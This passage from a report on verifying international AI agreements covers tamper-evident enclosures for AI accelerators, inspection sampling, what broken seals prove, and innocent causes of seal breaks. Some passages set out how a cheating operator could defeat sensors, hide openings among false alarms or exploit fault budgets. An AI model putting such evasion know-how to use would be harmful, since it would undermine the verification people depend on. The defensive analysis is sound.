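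The researchers left some problems unsolved. Complicated interiors can have dead spots where the signal barely changes. The system also needs a battery and must treat even a temporary loss of power as a possible break-in, because someone could have tampered with the monitor while it was off.

In a later experiment, an ordinary computer fan seriously interfered with detection. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, set the alarm threshold with the fan off and then turned it on. On average, 83 per cent of measurements taken without any intrusion then set off the alarm. When they raised the threshold enough to stop these false alarms, the system missed 77 per cent of the needles.

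They solved much of the problem with a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which a computer can switch between two states. They chose a setting in which the fan had little effect on the signal. This cut false alarms to 2.4 per cent at the original threshold, where the system missed 20 per cent of the needles. With the threshold reset for a running fan, there were no false alarms and the system missed 23 per cent of the needles. Changing the panel's settings unpredictably also made it harder for a simulated attacker to disguise an intrusion.

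The needles in this test were only 0.3 millimetres thick, and the system used a narrow band of radio frequencies to avoid interfering with other equipment. With a much wider band and the fan off, it detected every needle. An opened lid should be far easier to detect than a fine needle. But the researchers drilled the holes beforehand and kept their measuring equipment outside the case, and neither study tested a modern AI server, which produces more heat and has more airflow. A false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent per measurement would also be far too high for a system that measures continuously and destroys something at each alarm.

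### What certification shows

Cryptographic modules, the devices that store and use secret keys for banks and cloud companies, can be certified at one of four levels under the US standard FIPS 140-3. Level 1 requires little physical protection beyond production-grade components, and Level 2 adds tamper evidence. According to Staat and colleagues, a device at Level 3 or above must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its critical secrets.

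Two products certified under the FIPS scheme illustrate how much its upper levels can differ. The module behind Amazon's key management service has Level 3 physical security, and its documentation describes a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767, a card that plugs into a server, has Level 4 and constantly monitors its voltage, its temperature and a mesh around its circuits.

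Certification gives buyers an outside assessment, so they don't have to rely only on the manufacturer's claims, but it doesn't establish whether a state could break in. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public attack that had defeated these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers disclose little about how the protection works, which limits what outside researchers can examine. Petrie and Aarne conclude that state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available.

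### Getting heat out and data through

An AI accelerator can't simply go in the same kind of envelope as a cryptographic card, because all of the accelerator's heat has to cross the secure boundary. Petrie and Aarne put that heat at up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200 chip, about as much as a small electric heater.

The boundary could run between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. Technicians could then reach the cooling system without opening the enclosure, but the protective layer would have to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. An ordinary mesh embedded in plastic would work poorly because plastic insulates. The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the boundary and let air or liquid carry the heat through the wall.

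Air cooling requires openings in the enclosure wall, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool or a line of sight. Radio sensing could then check whether anyone had changed the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes with a similar protective layer inside them could pass through the wall. Alternatively, a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a separate loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the wall. This last option looks most secure because it leaves no open channel into the enclosure, but it adds parts that may need maintenance.

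These are design options, and Petrie and Aarne do not report building or testing any of them. Temperature also affects the sensors. Garb and colleagues measured drift between 20°C and 60°C, and this drift would occur daily near a chip that alternates between idling and full load. The designers of a PUF enclosure would therefore have to test it under realistic workloads.

Data are the other difficulty, because an attacker who can tap or alter the traffic between accelerators may not need to open anything. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to encrypt data that leave the enclosure. Using the Nvidia H100 as an example, they make a rough estimate of the work involved, as a share of the chip's computing power:

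| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the processor and its memory | About 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| Over the fast links to other accelerators | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| Over the connection to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

The cost therefore depends on what the enclosure contains. An enclosure that holds the memory as well as the processor avoids the largest cost. One that holds a whole rack may also keep many of the fast links inside, though a larger enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest as a rough guide that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly support the scheme. Encrypting the fast links might therefore be acceptable under a regulation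 but too expensive for a voluntary programme, unless dedicated circuits can encrypt the data more cheaply. Such circuits are already common in network cards and storage drives, but these usually handle less data.

One option Petrie and Aarne favour is to replace or reprogram the network card, which already sits between the accelerators and the wider network. Modern cards can handle up to 800 gigabits per second, and many can encrypt traffic as it passes. If the hardware could not keep up, it could check the authenticity of a random sample of the data, which would take much less processing but would not keep the rest of the data secret.

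### What happens after the alarm

Once a sensor detects an opening, the mildest automatic response is to erase secrets. In the flexHEG design described by Petrie and colleagues, these include the private key that the chip uses to sign its reports. A thief then can't steal the keys, and the opened chip can no longer sign reports that would make the verifier think it is intact. To alert someone quickly, Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send a message that all is well, and that staff investigate when one fails to arrive. A missing message would not prove tampering, because a broken cable would also stop it.

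Erasure does not stop the chip from calculating, so it cannot enforce a rule against an operator who is willing to cheat openly. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the accelerator permanently. The enclosure could hold charged capacitors that release a damaging voltage into critical parts. Engineers could add these to existing models because the main chip would not have to change. Manufacturers could instead build thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches into the chip, and the alarm would set them to a pattern that prevents the chip from working. These switches would be very effective but have to be part of the original design. The most experimental option is to put a small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface to burn out important components.

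If a false trigger erases the keys, the accelerator may still work perfectly, but the verifier has no reason to accept its records until someone trusted has examined it and installed new keys. If a false trigger permanently disables the chip, the operator has lost it. Even very reliable sensors would regularly cause false triggers at a large site. If each enclosure triggered falsely only once in a thousand years, a site with 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would still have about 100 false triggers a year.

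False triggers may also come in groups. Garb and colleagues mention one commercial security module that registers a tamper event whenever the temperature leaves the range from −20°C to 100°C. If similar sensors sat close to hot chips, a cooling failure could set them off in a whole row of machines. A power cut that outlasted the batteries would cause a similar problem for radio sensing. The operator could face hundreds of false alarms and a dispute about who should pay.

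Designers could reduce the risk by requiring two independent sensors to agree before the chip is destroyed. But an attacker could then save the chip by defeating only one of them. Petrie and Aarne want to avoid this weakness by letting each sensor act alone. A verifier who needs only reliable records of past use can avoid the problem by leaving out the destructive response.

### Products and standards for AI hardware

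Much of the technology above comes from laboratories or bank equipment. A few products and standards now address AI hardware or chips close to it, and they are at very different stages.

The chipmaker AMD has announced a tamper-resistant ("TR") version of its Versal chips, with a second chip full of sensors bonded to the back of the main one. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that the back of a modern chip is often exposed silicon, through which an attacker with the right equipment can observe or disturb the circuits. The sensor chip covers this whole surface, and the main chip won't start if someone tampers with the sensor chip or removes it. AMD also says the two chips are cryptographically bound. It has not explained the term, but this probably means that an attacker could not substitute another sensor chip.

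AMD calls this the first built-in protection of its kind in this class of chip, based on its own November 2026 analysis of competing products. The general idea dates back to at least 2017, when the French research institute CEA-Leti presented a protective shield for the back of chips, but cost has limited the use of such designs. If AMD can sell the protection as an ordinary catalogue part, that would be a real advance.

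So far, all the evidence comes from AMD, which does not expect to provide samples until the second half of 2027. TechRadar notes that independent testing cannot begin before then. AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified kinds of attack, but the product page does not link to the document that lists them. The Versal TR belongs to a family of adaptable chips for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking, and is not a data-centre GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider reprogrammable chips one option for the guarantee processor, so a part like this might eventually protect the device that monitors an accelerator, but not the accelerator itself.

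Makers of commercial AI hardware generally do not promise that it will withstand physical attacks. In September 2026, according to TechRadar, AMD declined to release a fix for a physical attack on its server processors because the product does not claim to resist such attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

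Their draft standard, published in March 2026, sets out what AI companies would need to protect their models against the most capable states. It requires comprehensive tamper protection for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. This protection must cover every place where confidential data are unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory, because a chip must decrypt data before working on them. The draft also calls for anti-tamper measures during design and manufacturing, physical inspections before first use and periodically afterwards, and encryption of all data that travel between accelerators. It does not specify which sensors to use, and the response to tampering may include erasing sensitive data.

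SL5 is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It proposes what companies should demand, but doesn't establish that any accelerator can meet those demands. It aims to make it possible to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and warns buyers to approach chipmakers early because security features take years to develop. SL5 is meant to protect a company's hardware against outsiders and disloyal staff, while treaty verification has to protect the evidence against the company or state that owns the hardware. The same enclosure could serve both purposes, but only if the owner could not secretly switch it off or replace its keys. SL5 also bans wireless devices from its most secure areas, so radio sensing might need an exemption.

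Another approach is to recognise the chip itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) describes a method that needs no special hardware. Many parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed, and that order identifies the chip. A verifier would record these fingerprints before the chip is sold and later have the chip repeat the test with new random settings. This could replace the stored key in the location check described earlier, which fails if someone extracts the key.

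Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and identified the right one 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run. When they used the better of two runs, they made no mistakes. They acknowledge that tests of a few dozen chips provide little evidence of how the method would perform on hundreds of thousands, and they have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

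Timing may be harder to solve. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the location check depends on how quickly the answer comes back. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal travelling at the speed of light to reach a chip more than 4,000 kilometres further away and return. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and call for hostile testers to try repeatedly to break the method.

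Happel works at TamperSec, which develops tamper-protection enclosures for AI hardware. The fingerprinting results come from the inventors' own tests and are not evidence of how well those enclosures work. A fingerprint can help show that a chip is the one the verifier registered, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a server had been opened, since someone could open it, tap its connections and close it again without changing the chip.

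## How many machines must be inspected, and what does a broken seal prove?

A large site may hold 100,000 accelerators, too many for inspectors to examine one by one, so the verifier has to inspect a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The sample size depends mostly on how much cheating the verifier wants to be able to detect, and much less on the size of the site.

### The chance of finding an altered machine

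Suppose an operator has altered a share f of its machines, and an inspector who examines an altered machine notices the alteration with probability s. A single random inspection then finds an alteration with probability fs, and finds nothing with probability 1 − fs. If the inspections are independent, the chance that n of them all find nothing is (1 − fs)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered machine is therefore:

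1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

If the operator has altered 1 per cent of its machines and the inspector never misses an alteration, 299 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the inspector notices only half of the alterations, the number doubles to 598. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of inspections needed is roughly 3 divided by the product of the fraction of machines altered and the chance that inspecting an altered machine reveals the alteration.

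| Share of machines altered | Inspections needed if the inspector notices every alteration | If the inspector notices half | If the inspector notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the size of the site. Cankaya uses this in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which gives similar figures for checks that never miss a flaw. In its table, 1,000 checks have a 63 per cent chance of catching a flaw that affects 0.1 per cent of devices, and 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance, however many devices the operator owns.

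The inspector must examine a much larger share of the site when only a few machines have been altered. If 10 of 100,000 machines are altered and the inspector never misses an alteration, the formula gives about 30,000 inspections. This is a slight overestimate because the formula allows the inspector to pick the same machine twice. If the inspector examines a share x of the site without repeats, the chance of missing any one altered machine is 1 − x, and the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − x)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when x is about 26 per cent, or 26,000 machines. If the inspector notices only half of the alterations in the machines examined, the number rises to about 52,000.

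*TPAD* (2015), which deals with malicious circuits hidden in chips, considers a similar problem in which testing a chip destroys it. It calculates that 8 per cent of a batch of 100,000 chips must be tested for 99 per cent confidence if 50 are altered. If 5 in a batch of 10,000 are altered, the share to be tested rises to 58 per cent, although the proportion of altered chips is the same. (The calculation above gives slightly higher figures, about 9 and 60 per cent.) When cheating is rare, the share of machines that must be inspected depends more on the number altered than on the proportion altered.

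The verifier therefore has to decide what it most needs to catch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, points out that inspectors need to examine only enough chips to catch at least one from each such run. If a forbidden run would need 5,000 altered accelerators at a site with 100,000, or 5 per cent, 59 perfect inspections of randomly chosen accelerators are enough. To catch someone who opens a single machine to steal a model's weights, the verifier would have to inspect 95,000 of them, so random sampling is almost useless against that kind of theft.

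*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) roughly estimates that, for a treaty limited to compute-intensive AI development in data centres, direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for checking civilian nuclear material. This assumes that someone first develops a secure and affordable way to inspect the hardware.

The formula also assumes that s applies independently to each inspection. But an operator would probably use the same method on every machine. If there is a 50 per cent chance that this method leaves no sign the inspector can recognise, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 per cent, even if the inspector examines every machine on the site. The Los Alamos team's record of defeating seals suggests that this is a real danger. More inspections would not solve this problem, but a second, different kind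 of check on each sampled machine might.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. An operator who knows next month's list can leave those machines alone or repair them in time.

### How much detection is enough to deter

A 95 per cent chance of detection is a convention from statistics, and deterrence may need much less. Aumann and Lindell (2009) developed the idea of a covert adversary while designing cryptographic protocols in which two parties compute something together without trusting each other. Protocols that made cheating impossible were inefficient, so theirs guaranteed only that honest parties would detect cheating with good probability. They argued that this was sufficient in many settings.

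Cankaya applies their idea to AI treaties and turns it into a condition. A covert adversary will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

For example, if cheating would bring a company $100 million and being caught would cost it $500 million, any chance of detection above 20 per cent should deter it. If 1 per cent of machines are altered and inspections always detect the alteration, the verifier needs 23 inspections to exceed a 20 per cent chance of detection, compared with 299 for a 95 per cent chance. In theory, a higher penalty can therefore replace many inspections.

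Verification that meets the condition can deter cheating without reliably stopping a country that cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain their AI development. In its example, the trailing country would have to hide an advance for 12 months. To make cheating no better than cooperating, verification has to produce a finding only about once every 31 months on average, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching the advance in time. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

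If the other side could tolerate no more than a 10 per cent chance of success, the same model would require a finding about every five months, six times as often. More verification costs more, and neither country will join if the cost exceeds what it gains from the agreement. A regulator that supervises many firms can probably accept the lower level of verification, since an occasional undetected violation would not be a disaster, but a state that fears falling permanently behind a rival probably can't.

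The condition also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. That is a strong assumption if the only evidence is a broken seal.

### What a broken seal proves

The calculations so far assume that an honest machine always looks intact. In practice, some seals will break for innocent reasons, which the next section describes, and in some of those cases nobody will be able to explain the damage.

Suppose this happens to 2 per cent of the racks at a site each year. An inspector who checks 299 racks at an honest site will then find about six broken seals, and the chance of finding none is only about 0.2 per cent. If the operator has also tampered with 1 per cent of the racks, the inspector will find about nine. An inspector who finds seven or eight has learned very little, because the sample is large enough to catch tampered racks but too small to distinguish tampering from innocent breaks.

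Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular broken seal means cheating. It requires three numbers, and the ones used here are purely illustrative. In a given year, hostile openings affect 1 rack in 1,000. Inspectors detect 90 per cent of them. Unexplained innocent breaks affect 2 per cent of the remaining racks. The probability of cheating, given a broken seal, is then:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

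The table shows the result as a count of racks. The right-hand column gives the count if better records of repairs and accidents explain most of the innocent breaks, so that only 0.1 per cent of racks have an unexplained one.

| Out of 10,000 racks in a year | Poor records | Good records |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile openings | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile openings that inspectors detect | 9 | 9 |
| Innocent breaks that remain unexplained | 200 | 10 |
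| Chance that an unexplained broken seal means cheating | About 4% | About 47% |

The seal is equally good in both columns, but better records make a broken seal about eleven times more likely to mean cheating. If inspectors detected every hostile opening instead of 90 per cent, the probability of cheating in the left-hand column would rise only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore examine the maintenance records closely before it pays for a more sensitive seal.

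The 47 per cent figure assumes that the records explain only innocent breaks, but an operator who plans to tamper will also plan to file a false repair order. If false paperwork explained away half of the hostile openings, the probability in the right-hand column would fall to about 31 per cent. More seriously, inspectors would no longer suspect half of the hostile openings they detected. Records that the operator cannot secretly edit would reduce this risk.

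The result also depends heavily on how common cheating was, which nobody knows. With poor records, 83 per cent of broken seals would be due to cheating if hostile openings affected 1 rack in 10, but less than 0.05 per cent would be if they affected 1 in 100,000. Rival governments will start from very different estimates of each other's honesty, so they could agree on every fact about a seal and still disagree about what it proved.

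Seals are much better for clearing untouched machines than for proving that someone tampered with one. In the same example, an intact seal reduces the chance that someone has tampered with a rack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800.

*Calling Out Cheaters* addresses a version of this problem in cryptography. In the basic model of covert security, an honest party who detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else, such as a judge. The paper proposes a protocol that gives the honest party a publishable certificate of the cheating, which a dishonest party cannot forge to frame someone innocent. It argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would then make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating.

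A broken seal shows that something happened to the seal but not who did it, and an inspector who wanted to embarrass a rival state could break one on purpose. Signed records from an electronic seal are better evidence because they can at least show when it was opened, in a form that outsiders can check.

### From a broken seal to an explanation

Cankaya uses "the attribution problem" for the general difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction. His draft is mainly about digital records, where the operator sends the verifier short fingerprints of its data and must later produce data that match them. A mismatch, he writes, could come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an unusual case. Deterrence weakens if the operator can plausibly dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats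 every malfunction as a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

In the earlier example, the company stands to gain $100 million by cheating and risks losing $500 million. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is $475 million, so it should not cheat. But if the verifier attributed only one in ten detected breaks to cheating, the expected loss would fall to $47.5 million, and cheating would pay.

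Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system before deployment to learn what false alarms it typically produces and why. He also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure for escalating disclosure and investigation until they can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. He doesn't specify what the investigation would involve, because that is partly a political matter, and he asks readers what procedure would satisfy both parties.

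Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, fill in some of the detail. They list responses to ambiguous findings in increasing order of severity, and most of them carry over to a broken seal:

1. **Ask for clarification.** The operator explains the break and supplies its records. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for this purpose.
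2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** The verifier inspects more machines in the same hall or interviews more of its staff. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility re-establish its physical inventory, which is slow and expensive.
3. **Use more intrusive methods.** A test that normally answers only "compliant" or "not compliant" could reveal more, or people could look directly at material that only automated programs usually see.
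4. **Pause the machines.** In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.

They add that the enforcing parties could apply partial penalties, so that nobody could build up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

The early steps make sense even when cheating is unlikely, because they are cheap and their inconvenience gives the operator a reason to prevent accidental breaks. The later steps are hard to justify by a broken seal alone. If a broken seal means cheating 4 per cent of the time, 24 out of every 25 pauses made on that basis would shut down an honest operator. A pause would need other evidence, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use.

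Staging also keeps the work manageable. In the example of 10,000 racks, inspectors find 209 unexplained broken seals. With good records, the number falls to 19, which a laboratory could plausibly examine in a year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests moving chips to a neutral site for inspection, since the servers that hold them are usually easy to remove. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US export-control agency could keep spare chips to lend to owners while it examines theirs. Under their scheme, signs of tampering or a late return lead to further investigation or an on-site audit, but do not count as proof of a violation.

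Suppose the laboratory detects tampering in 80 per cent of the machines that were tampered with and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of the others. About seven of the nine cheating cases would test positive, along with an average of 0.1 innocent cases. Nearly 99 per cent of positive results would therefore be cases of cheating. Three weak or moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, provided that no single trick defeats all of them.

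Other fields use the same approach. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) simulates a fleet of inspection spacecraft that check satellites for nuclear warheads with a beam of radiation. The designers accept in advance that one innocent satellite in 1,000 will trigger an alarm, which gives at most about ten false alarms. An inspection craft then scans each flagged satellite again from closer range or with a higher dose, which should show whether it carries a warhead.

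That comparison is a little too encouraging for seals, because a warhead is still there when inspectors look again, but they can't go back and observe a server being opened. If the intruder fitted a device inside the server or damaged a chip, there is physical evidence for a laboratory to find. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that most physical attacks on a chip would leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. But if the intruder only connected a cable for a night and then removed it, a second inspection may find nothing, and the investigation will depend entirely on the cameras and logs. Cankaya wants a procedure that always ends in attribution to error or malice, but for some broken seals that won't be possible.

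### Can a cheater hide among the false alarms?

One reader of the forum version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that the covert-adversary condition works only if an alarm means cheating. If the system produces many false alarms, a cheater can keep its violations within the normal level of noise and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms. The reader added that the rate of false alarms limits what any later procedure can attribute, whoever runs it. The comment was about AI programs that would judge whether a workload broke the rules, but it applies just as well to seals.

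The draft says that such programs need a low false-positive rate, and it offers a related idea, the fault budget. A device that belongs to the verifier could leak the operator's secrets one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious. The draft uses this budget only to restrain the verifier. This report extends it to the operator's broken seals, and whether that answers the objection depends on the numbers.

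If a site has 2,000 racks and 2 per cent of them have unexplained innocent seal breaks each year, a verifier who checks every seal annually should expect about 40. The number will vary by chance, so the two sides might set the budget for such breaks at 53, which an honest operator would exceed about one year in fifty. If the operator also opened 100 racks for a forbidden training run and inspectors detected 90 per cent of the openings, the total would rise to about 128. Innocent breaks could not plausibly explain that total, even though no single broken seal proves cheating.

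Smaller violations can go undetected, because the gap between the 40 innocent breaks expected and the budget of 53 leaves room for about 13 hostile openings in an average year. If better records cut unexplained innocent breaks to 0.1 per cent of racks, the verifier would expect two a year and could set the budget at five, leaving room for three hostile openings.

The operator has considerable control over the number of accidental breaks. By training its technicians, it could cut them from 40 to 10 and use the other 43 places in the fault budget for deliberate openings, and the total would look normal. Another reader of the draft suspected that the operator could exploit its influence over the sampling rules and the fault budget, and that seems right here. If breaks are investigated only when the total exceeds the budget, a cheating operator could deliberately open some machines without being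 questioned.

The verifier can avoid this by continuing to investigate below the limit. Whatever the total, it could select one in five unexplained broken seals at random and send those machines for a full examination, which at this site would mean about ten examinations a year. If the examinations always recognised tampering, an operator with 13 detected but unexplained openings would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping (0.8¹³). If they recognised it half the time, the chance would be about 25 per cent. Random, compulsory selection also addresses the worry that inspectors will learn to ignore alarms, because they could not dismiss the ones selected.

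This is a reasonable answer to the objection when the rule concerns large training runs, but a poor one when a single opening would do serious harm, because one hostile opening would have at least an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a full examination.

The calculation also treats innocent breaks as independent, but a cooling failure or a rushed round of repairs could cause many at once. An operator could wait for such an event, or arrange one, and open the machines it wanted among the others. The annual number of breaks would exceed the budget, but the operator would have a true and well-documented explanation for most of them. The verifier would do better to treat the whole affected row as unverified and sample it again from scratch than to accept one explanation for all the broken seals.

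## Why would an honest operator open a sealed machine?

The fault budget in the previous section assumed that 2 per cent of racks would have an unexplained seal break each year. Openings that the operator can explain will be far more common, because accelerators fail often and have to be replaced. No operator appears to have published a record of running sealed accelerators at scale, so the reasons below come from ordinary data-centre work. Examples without a named source are illustrations.

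### Six innocent explanations

Planned repair is probably the most common reason. A GPU's memory has spare rows that automatically replace faulty ones, and the spares may eventually run out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, watch for this and replace GPUs that report it repeatedly. This kind of repair is fairly easy to explain because the errors began before anyone opened the machine.

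Some planned repairs are unnecessary because the machine is healthy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, warns that people commonly blame the wrong component when a symptom has several possible causes. A server that seems to have stopped may only be waiting for a faulty one. If a technician opened the waiting server and found nothing to replace, the verifier would see a broken seal and no repair to explain it.

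In an emergency, an honest operator may have to open a sealed machine without waiting for permission. If coolant leaks inside a rack, a technician may have to open it within minutes to save the equipment below. Firefighters will break anything that blocks their way to a fire, and an electrical fault may require someone to reach a part behind a seal. Water, smoke or heat damage will usually support the operator's explanation, although an operator could cause a small leak on purpose.

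Accidents can break a seal. A trolley may hit a rack door, or someone may pull a cable and tear the label across its connector. A technician with a repair order for rack 14 may open rack 41 by mistake.

Sometimes a contractor or another tenant opens the machine. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that many hardware failures in IBM's AI clusters required repair by the vendor, whose engineers may know nothing about the seals. A company that rents machines from a provider may never handle them itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of its server failures to power faults, which the provider fixed. In a building that several companies share, one tenant's staff could also open another's rack. The operator that promised to keep the seals intact might learn that a machine was opened only afterwards.

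A false alarm or an aged seal can make a machine look as if someone has opened it when nobody has. Glue dries out, optical fibres crack and backup batteries die. A power failure may also trigger sensors that treat any loss of power as a break-in. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, one of them after a tornado disturbed its power supply. An inspector who arrives weeks later may be unable to tell whether a seal failed by itself or somebody broke it.

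People may also break a seal without knowing that it has legal force. A technician could mistake it for a warranty sticker and peel it off. Someone who bought the server second-hand might never have heard of the monitoring scheme.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same event. For example, a contractor doing a planned repair might mistake the seal for a warranty sticker. In most of the examples somebody opened the machine deliberately, so showing that an opening was deliberate doesn't prove cheating. Planned repairs also give a cheating operator the best cover, because a technician has tools and plenty of time to work inside the machine.

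### How often accelerators fail

Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 gives a useful, if dated, baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory caused 72. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician normally has to replace both together. If each of these 220 interruptions counts as one failure, the annual rate is:

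220 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 9% per GPU

At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have six or seven failures a year. (The paper prints 30.1 per cent as the share caused by faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35 per cent. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

A later training job at Meta had a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9 per cent of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4 per cent. If each server held eight GPUs, these two causes together amount to about 3 per cent per GPU per year, or two to three failures a year in a 72-GPU rack. Another 18 per cent of interruptions came from devices on the server's internal connections, including some GPUs. Counting all of these as GPU failures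 would raise the annual rate to about 5 per cent.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in faulty GPU computation to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a bad GPU stops it from interrupting training, but someone may still have to repair or replace it, so repairs may have fallen less than interruptions.

They also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as many failures per GPU as in the smaller job. If the causes were the same, GPU and memory faults would again affect about 9 per cent of GPUs a year. IBM's experience seems similar. *ReviveMoE* gives its hardware failure rate as 2 to 5 per cent a month, or 3 to 7.5 per cent per GPU per year if that rate refers to servers with eight GPUs each.

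An annual failure rate of 3 to 9 per cent therefore seems reasonable for planning. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 8 to 25 such failures a day.

The failure rate also changes over time. On one of Meta's research clusters it varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in one period, and a few servers with bad network links caused a later spike. When engineers added a new automatic health check, the measured rate often rose because the check revealed faults that had probably been there before. A verifier that set its fault budget during a month with few failures could accuse an honest operator when failures increased, or penalise it for monitoring its machines more carefully.

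### Why a failure does not always mean an opening

Interruptions to training often don't require anyone to open the machine. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) defines a "hardware-operable failure" as one after which training can resume on the same machines without a reset, repair or replacement. For example, a memory error may stop a program but leave the rest of the GPU's memory usable. The paper cites a report in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73 per cent. Technicians can fix some of the remaining failures remotely, by resetting a machine or correcting its software.

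Kim and colleagues expect failures of this kind to become more common as chips get better at containing errors. But newer chips also have more memory that can fail. They cite a production study in which H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as older A100s, which had less than half the memory.

Several interruptions can also come from one machine. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. If technicians replaced the faulty part in each server, those 37 interruptions would lead to only seven openings.

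Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and the Beam team's software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically. These figures describe how the work resumed, but they are easy to misread as showing that the hardware rarely needs repair. Software can move a job from a broken server to a healthy one in minutes, but someone must eventually replace the broken part.

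Technicians may also open machines that haven't caused an interruption, for example to replace a noisy fan or install an upgrade, so interruption counts are only a rough guide to how often seals would break. To find out how often technicians open machines, the verifier needs the operator's maintenance records or a trial with sealed hardware.

### The size of the enclosure

A designer can enclose one accelerator, a tray, a rack or more. Petrie and Aarne think that larger enclosures would probably be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't need to fit closely around a particular chip and can follow standard tray or rack dimensions. But every repair exposes everything else in the enclosure.

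Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, with nine more trays for the switches that connect them (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026). The table applies the 3 and 9 per cent failure rates to such a rack, counting one opening for each GPU failure and none for any other cause.

| What the enclosure surrounds | GPUs exposed by each opening | Openings per enclosure per year | Chance that it stays closed all year |
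|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 91 to 97% |
| One tray | 4 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 70 to 89% |
| The whole rack | 72 | 2.2 to 6.5 | 0.1 to 12% |

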